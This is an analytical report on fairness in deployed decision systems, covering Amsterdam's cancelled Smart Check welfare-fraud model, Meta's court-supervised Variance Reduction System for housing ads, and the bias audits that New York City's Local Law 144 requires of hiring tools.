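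| Main weakness | Many tests, and few women | Only three areas | One hospital, and no test of change over time |

The patient selection study shows the value of letting outsiders examine a system in use, and people often cite it as a reason to monitor systems after launch. But the fault was in the system's target from the start, so the study isn't evidence of drift. The developer could have found the fault before launch by comparing scores with illnesses in old medical records. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used systems, including this one, but it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

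The surgery and property tax studies are much better evidence that fairness changes during use. They are also compatible with the stable gaps in Ding and colleagues' census experiments, since the racial gap in the readmission model was stable too. Cook County's housing market changed much less evenly. From 2017 to 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive. An organisation could look for uneven changes like this even when it can't measure errors directly.

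None of the three studies can show how often deployed systems become unfair, because researchers study places with unusually good records that most organisations lack. In Cook County, for example, each home sale provides a price to compare with the assessed value.

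## Amsterdam's trial of a corrected welfare model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Its developers found a bias against migrants, corrected it, and tried the model on real applicants in 2023. New biases appeared, mostly in the opposite direction, and the city cancelled the project.

The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests on its own data for the journalists. Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by an investigative newsroom, and from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a longer article from the same investigation.

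Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In a scandal over childcare benefits, the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

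Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening so that fewer people would be investigated and a higher share of investigations would be justified. People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, and the city projected that the change would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

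### The model and its training records

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute. The designers also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, though they knew other features might do the same.

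The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the data included only people who had already raised suspicion. More than half of the cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

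### Which wrong flags to count

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share* across groups. This is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. The city reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. City data scientists had used similar reasoning for an earlier model of illegal holiday rentals, as they explained on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

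Lighthouse Reports calculated several metrics for the first version of Smart Check:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

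By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants. But among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. By another metric, the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

The first two gaps differ so much because these figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group merited investigation. The choice of measure would matter less among ordinary applicants. If only 10% of one group and 5% of the other merited investigation, equal false positive shares of 10% would mean false positive rates of 11.1% and 10.5%.

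The city's metric is also easier to calculate, because it requires investigating only the people the model flags. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had made mistakes.

### The participants' council objects

In autumn 2021 the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. (The city was also looking for honest mistakes, so the 3% figure understates what it hoped to find.)

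The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes this as citizen participation that played "a crucial role" in development. The council had changed the model, but its main advice was not to use one. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that everyone had been against it.

### The first test and the correction

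The city then ran the model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People of non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those of Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

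The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups.

The developers corrected the model by reweighing its training records. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that didn't merit investigation. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

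The developers did not try to correct other gaps. The model still wrongly flagged men about as often as before. The gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city's bias analysis hadn't covered whether applicants had children.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, disagreed and warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

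### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, though the city's pages list an April start. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and people with children more likely than people without. The number of investigations rose, although the project was meant to reduce it, and the share that turned out to be justified barely changed.

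Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. De Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that the model hadn't proved useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

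### Why the gaps reversed

Wrong flags had become more common relative to missed cases, which Lighthouse Reports takes as a sign that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations. A model trained on records in which more than half of the cases merit investigation will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. The city could have raised the cut-off, which might also have changed the gaps between groups, since these can vary with the cut-off. But there is no particular reason to expect a low cut-off to reverse them.

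A difference between the populations is a more plausible explanation. The training records covered people who had already aroused suspicion, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Reweighing balances only the training records. If the original bias against non-Dutch people was weaker among the 2023 applicants than in the earlier data, the same correction would go too far and put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage.

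This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it less easily explains the one by sex, because the developers never corrected for sex and the reweighted model still disadvantaged men in testing. Something other than the correction probably changed between the tests and the pilot, perhaps the mix of applicants or how staff judged them.

Staff judgement matters because a flag counts as wrong only if an investigator finds nothing. If the pilot's investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than the experts in the earlier test had, the model would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often. The caseworkers' wrong flags had followed the same pattern, though that may be a coincidence. Because the label is so subjective, it is hard to rule out that a difference in investigators' judgement explains the result.

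Chance could also explain part of the result. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, there would be about a one in six chance of a gap at least that large in either direction. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in thirty. The city compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one such gap would appear by chance.

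With the lower rates, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,600 applications every three months, reaching that number would have taken a year, about as long as de Koning asked for. A year-long pilot would have made the measurements more reliable, but it would have exposed four times as many applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

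De Zwart's objection to correcting one attribute at a time best fits the result for parents. The model already disadvantaged parents before the pilot, and the disadvantage had grown after reweighing, so a pre-launch test that included parenthood could have found it.

### Conflicting and missing figures

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. On its openresearch.amsterdam page, the city reports that the final evaluation found the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. If investigations rise and the share that are justified stays the same, the number of unjustified ones must also rise. The city may have used a different definition or baseline, but it gives no figures on the page. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because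 the organisation explains its calculations and published the underlying totals.

Those totals still came from the city, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The journalists designed tests and the city returned the results. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall pattern was similar. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but nobody can fully check the test result on which the city based its decision to launch.

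It is also unclear whether the model was fairer than caseworkers during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city no longer had anything to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center instead describes a human reviewing the same applications. Neither account gives results by group for any such review.

### A failed correction or a successful trial?

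It is fair to say that removing bias at the design stage failed for Smart Check. The developers closed the gap they were targeting, and a test on old applications gave them enough confidence to launch, but the result did not hold for new applicants. The trial is weaker evidence against design-stage bias removal in general, because the city used one of the simplest methods, with doubtful labels and unrepresentative training records. In the census experiments, by contrast, corrections made with better data lasted four years.

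The more favourable reading is that the staged launch worked. The city picked a metric in advance, tested the model without consequences for applicants, measured it again in a limited pilot, and had an official with the authority to stop it. It spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and withdrew the model before it could affect many more people. However, the city had not decided how much evidence of fairness would be enough. De Koning said that it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but no pilot of 1,600 people could have done that.

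The city's audit office had raised the same issue in general terms that autumn. The city's executive accepted the office's advice to discuss with the city council how much certainty to seek when ruling out bias, in a letter dated about seven weeks before the cancellation (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but it suggests that the city had no settled standard while the pilot was running.

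Both readings rest on the assumption that the project was worth trying. The Participation Council had rejected it before the first test, and its objections would have stood even if the model had produced equal shares of false positives across groups. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork that benefits require and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

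When the city cancelled the model, the work went back to caseworkers, whom its analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers this a decision in its own right, since the old process has biases too. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

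## Meta's court-supervised correction of housing ads

In January 2023 Meta began adjusting who saw housing ads in the United States while the ads were running, under a settlement that a federal court supervised. Meta's system repeatedly measured each ad's audience and corrected it, whereas Amsterdam had corrected its welfare model once, before the pilot.

The first complaints about Facebook's housing ads concerned targeting. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans and others from seeing their ads, and a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance restricted those options. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), concern then shifted to delivery, the use of machine learning to select which people in the advertiser's chosen audience see an ad.

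### How a neutral advertiser gets a skewed audience

Whenever a user could be shown an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf.

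Suppose a landlord targets an apartment ad at equal numbers of men and women and bids 5 for everyone. The ad has a quality score of 0.02, and Meta's model predicts that 2% of women and 1.5% of men would click (all figures are invented). The ad is then worth 0.12 in an auction for a woman and 0.095 in an auction for a man. If the best rival ad is always worth 0.11, the landlord's ad wins every auction for a woman and loses every auction for a man. The value of rival ads varies in practice, so the skew would be smaller, but it would still occur without the landlord requesting it. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers can't target by sex, age or zip code.

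### What the settlement required

The government sued Meta on June 21, 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. The suit was the Justice Department's first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing ads as well as housing itself. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises three claims: that Meta encouraged advertisers to target by protected characteristics, that it used those characteristics to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on them. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

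The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) mostly used prohibitions to address targeting. Meta had to stop using its lookalike tool for housing ads and could not offer housing advertisers any targeting option related to a protected characteristic. For delivery, the agreement required Meta to build a new system to reduce differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. Meta called this the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed.

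The parties signed the settlement before agreeing on how large a difference was acceptable. Without that agreement, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022. They needed a short extension and reached an agreement in January 2023.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system goes through four steps for each ad:

1. **Eligible ratio.** Meta takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. It then calculates each group's share of all the ad impressions (showings of an ad) that those users received.
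2. **Delivery ratio.** Once the ad has been running for a while, Meta calculates each group's share of that ad's own impressions.
3. **Variance.** Meta adds up the absolute differences between the two ratios and halves the total.
4. **Bid adjustment.** A machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the ratios closer together, and the measurement starts again.

The eligible ratio counts impressions, so people who see more ads count more. If 600 eligible men each saw 100 ads in the past month and 400 eligible women each saw 150, each group received 60,000 impressions. The baseline is therefore 50/50, although 60% of the people are men.

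Suppose the landlord's ad has a baseline of 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of its impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to the other to match the baseline, here 100 in every 1,000, and it differs from variance in ordinary statistics. Meta halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, once as a surplus for women and once as a shortfall for men.

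In the apartment example, multiplying the bid for men by 1.3 would raise the ad's value to 0.1175, enough to beat the rival ad. Multiplying the bid for women by 0.8 would lower its value to 0.10, and the ad would lose. Either change would reduce the difference in how often men and women see the ad, but only the first would show it to people who would otherwise not have seen it.

The module receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not any individual's sex or race, and predicts which adjustment is most likely to help. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

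### The targets

The settlement set targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a limit, rather than requiring every ad to have a low variance. The targets rose in stages during 2023. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions and compares the first review period, reported in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), with the fifth, reported in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

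| Variance limit | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. But the coverage figures don't show how many ads would have been within the limits without the system.

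A 10% limit is also looser than it sounds. In the 40/60 example, men's share is 0.8 times their baseline share and women's is 1.2 times theirs. The ratio is 0.67, which would be below the four-fifths threshold if that rule applied to ads. A 45/55 split, with a variance of 5%, gives a ratio of 0.82, just above the threshold.

Small groups have less protection. If black users make up 12% of the baseline but receive only 2% of an ad's impressions, a sixth of their proportional share, the variance can still be only 10%.

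### What the reviewer could check

Every four months Meta had to send a compliance report to the government and to an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. If Meta missed the targets, it had to explain why and how it would respond. If it missed them for two periods in a row, the parties could start the formal dispute process, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to the judge. A failure could therefore have lasted most of a year before reaching the court.

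For each ad, Guidehouse received a coded identifier, the baseline and actual impression counts for each group, and Meta's variance figure. It recalculated variance and coverage from the impression counts, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that the counts were right, because they also came from Meta.

Besides repeating Meta's calculations, Guidehouse tested them from the start by having Meta process a set of invented users and ads, because it had no records of individual users. In the first review, Guidehouse found that 54.2% of the invented ads had a variance of 5% or less. Meta's figure, with the privacy noise added, averaged 32.9% over 30 runs. The noise made Meta's results look worse in that test, so the gap doesn't suggest that Meta was overstating its performance. But the noise could badly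 distort the figure for a single ad. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the runs, although the underlying impressions hadn't changed.

Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own and received no information about costs. Even if it had run test ads, Meta could have attributed any discrepancy to the noise. The settlement let the reviewer ask for more information, and if Meta refused and talks failed, Meta and the government had to take the dispute to court. But Meta only had to provide information needed to verify the agreed metrics, which did not include how many people saw an ad or what it cost to reach them.

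### The same ads with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside Meta, using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran two copies of each ad for 24 hours with the same $20 budget, and declared one copy to be a housing ad, which turns the VRS on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and the researchers expected some of them to reach a skewed audience without correction. They didn't use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, which would have left no undeclared copy for comparison.

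Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by sex and race. Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so to test for race, the researchers listed only black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. Six ads, three audiences, and separate tests for sex and race gave them 36 pairs.

The system reduced variance by race in all 18 pairs of ads. The uncorrected ads were all above 10%, while the corrected ads were all below 10%, and 15 of them were below 5%. There was less to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads were already below 5%.

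The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected ads. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the system works. But the finding is probably sound, because the estimate (42% black and 58% white) was very close to the mix of voters whose details Meta had matched to accounts (43% and 57%).

On average, the corrected copies also reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. The researchers broke the results down by group for the hair product, which they expected to skew towards black women. In four of six pairs, the system levelled down, showing the ad less to both groups.

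These were small campaigns for products other than housing, so the percentages may not hold for a large property company. The two copies also ran on different audiences, to stop them bidding against each other, and may have faced different competition. The study is still the best evidence on how the system affected advertisers and users, since the official reviews didn't examine its effects on either group.

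### Three ways to meet the targets without helping people

Imana and colleagues also examined what the settlement would have allowed Meta to do. They first object that the settlement counted impressions instead of people. With a 50/50 baseline, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

Second, every ad above the minimum size counted equally towards coverage, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million, so a company could meet the targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest ones alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions.

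The researchers don't show that Meta did this, and the Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads. But the coverage figures alone couldn't have revealed it. The researchers suggest setting separate targets for large and small advertisers, and having the reviewer compare the ads that pass with those that fail.

Third, the targets allowed Meta to level down by reducing a difference through showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group. In the apartment example, lowering the bid for women would remove the difference, but nobody would see the ad in those auctions. A requirement that total impressions not fall would have prevented this.

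They propose dividing the budget instead. They ran four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, black men and black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In 36 comparisons, the divided budget nearly always reached more people in each group at a lower cost. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, however. Most advertisers also don't know their audience's race, so Meta would probably have to divide the budget for them. Dividing it explicitly by race might also be harder to defend in court than the VRS, for the same reason as separate cut-offs for each group. Still, the result shows that fairer delivery can cost less than it did under Meta's system.

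*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an assessment for the advocacy group Upturn, concludes that the VRS falls short of minimum standards. It draws on the same experiments, with advice from two of the researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation. But it adds that the system doesn't cover disability or national origin, only race and sex, and ignores combinations of race and sex. If half the baseline is female and half is black, an ad shown only to black women and white men, in equal numbers, has zero variance on both measures. Ebadolahi also wants a goal that, unlike the eligible ratio, doesn't depend on earlier ad delivery.

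Meta's own account is more favourable. Its deputy general counsel, Austin (2023), says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system makes the actual audience more closely reflect the eligible one while protecting privacy. The paired ads support the claim about audiences. Austin also says that Meta couldn't wait for the industry to agree on an approach to fairness, which is a reasonable defence of launching an imperfect system.

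The critics mostly object to what the settlement required. Meta met its targets in the published reviews, and Guidehouse could have kept verifying them every four months without discovering that the ads were reaching fewer people. Ongoing monitoring enforces only the chosen metric, so the people who write that metric need to test it for loopholes as carefully as developers test a model. Here, they could have run a few dozen paired ads before approving the targets.

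### Outside the court's supervision

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States in 2023, and announced a further extension to housing and employment ads in Canada. Imana and colleagues tested the US extension with the hair-product ad. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the VRS and 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad. When they declared it an employment or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, much closer to the result without the VRS. The test covered only one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was considerably weaker. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for employment and credit ads, and the researchers want it to publish whatever targets it uses.

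The court's supervision of housing ads was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the judge approved the settlement. The court could enforce the agreement only during that term, and the agreement did not require Meta to run the system or report on it afterwards. As of November 2025, the court docket had no entries after January 2023, so neither side seems to have tried to end the supervision early by then. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews. The four-month schedule implies about ten by the end of April 2026, and the later ones may have taken place without being listed.

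It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Its advertising policies still had a rule on declaring special categories of ads in July 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026), but Meta could keep that rule and stop adjusting the bids. An outsider could check by repeating the paired-ad test. If ads declared as housing now reach audiences as skewed as undeclared ones do, Meta has probably switched off or weakened the correction.

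## How audits differ before and after launch

Guidehouse confirmed Meta's arithmetic but never received the data that would have shown whether housing ads were reaching fewer people. Auditors can only find problems in the material they get, and that material changes a lot once a system is in use. For a hiring model, the two kinds of audit look roughly like this:

| | Before launch | After launch |
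|---|---|---|
| Object | The target, the training data and the model | Decisions about real applicants, and what happened next |
| Data | Stored test records | Live logs |
| Access needed | Design documents, the model and the people who built it | The employer's records, including recruiters' final decisions |
| Timing | Once for each version | Continuously, or whenever something triggers an audit |
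| Statistics | One planned test for each metric | Tests that stay valid under repeated checking |
| Result | A certificate for one version, or a refusal to launch | An alert that a named person has to act on |

The vendor usually holds the material needed for a pre-launch audit, and the employer holds the material needed for a post-launch audit. So a vendor can commission an excellent pre-launch audit and still be unable to tell any particular customer whether that customer's hiring is fair.

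### An internal audit before launch

The best-known model for a pre-launch audit is probably *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They wanted a company's own auditors to examine a system while engineers were still building it, and borrowed ideas from industries such as aerospace and medical devices. The process has five stages:

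1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the intended use with the company's stated principles, and ask whom the system could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who is building the system, who will use it and who will be subject to its decisions, and they interview the staff involved.
3. **Collecting documents.** Developers supply a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, and a model card, which reports how well the model performs for different groups.
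4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the developers, and the company decides whether to go ahead.

Auditors use fairness metrics mainly during testing, but the scoping and mapping stages may matter more. In those stages, an auditor could have asked why the healthcare model predicted costs, or why Amsterdam's bias analysis left out parents.

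Raji and colleagues illustrated the framework with hypothetical projects, so their paper is not evidence that such audits work. Internal auditors can question engineers and read documents that outsiders rarely see, but they work for the company that wants to launch. They also examine the system before anyone has used it, so they can only predict how recruiters will treat the scores.

### New York's yearly audit

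New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

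The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of making selections, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median.

The audit has no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that number and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees, so a tool that picked people at random would score very well.

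Counting scores above the median can mislead, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each group, and 50 in each are above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 are from Group A and 5 from Group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The audits that Local Law 144 requires therefore fall somewhere between the two kinds of audit. Most of the data come from real use, as in monitoring, but the calculation happens once a year, and nobody has to respond to the result.

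### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The city kept no central list, and employers put the reports in different parts of their websites.

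About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from the tool's use. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Results like these don't measure how the tool treats applicants.

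Historical data can come from several employers that use the same tool, and the law lets an employer rely on a pooled audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Pooling can hide a low impact ratio at one employer. Suppose a large employer has 900 applicants from each group and invites 50% of Group A and 48% of Group B, while a small one has 100 from each and invites 50% and 30%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.92, although the small employer's own ratio is 0.6. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits that different companies had posted for what seemed to be the same tools. Pooling may explain this, but they couldn't establish the cause.

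Basic facts were often missing too. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date in 86% of audits, and they couldn't identify the job in 62%.

Just over half the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure makes the results look worse than they are, because an audit that covers every combination of sex and race contains a couple of dozen ratios, some for very small groups. If 4% of all ratios fell below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

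The law compares each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If auditors apply a one-line formula differently, regulators should probably expect more trouble with complicated metrics.

### How missing data can reverse a result

In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. In several audits, the applicants left out far outnumbered those whose group was known.

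Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group, they supposed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, and worked out the lowest and highest possible selection rates:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose an employer's tool selects 250 of 500 applicants known to be in Group A and 90 of 200 known to be in Group B. The rates are 50% and 45%, so Group B's impact ratio is 0.9. The group of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were in Group B and the tool rejected them, Group B's rate would be 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and its ratio would be 0.6. If all 100 were in Group B and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.27.

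Among audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this worst-case assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues say is unlikely to hold. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%. Even that is pessimistic, because it allows for the possibility that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants. Employers know which of these applicants they selected, so they could easily narrow the range by publishing the number.

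### Employers that published nothing

Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

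The evidence doesn't show that almost every employer is breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can legally publish nothing if it decides that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

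This also makes the published numbers hard to interpret. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But an employer that expects a low ratio has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published ratios may be better than typical ones.

### What the city found, and what it missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller's office audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

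These numbers are an indictment of the department's reviews, but they don't give a rate of non-compliance. The 17 are potential violations, which may not mean 17 companies. As Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Any employer that had ignored the law completely was outside the sample. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits.)

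The complaints system worked even less well. Auditors phoned the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about these tools in the whole period. Applicants who don't know why they were rejected also have little basis for a complaint.

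The department's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it didn't do so when deciding whether companies had broken the rules.

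The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or investigate all 17 potential violations. Those refusals seem hard to defend, since the audit had just shown that complaints weren't getting through.

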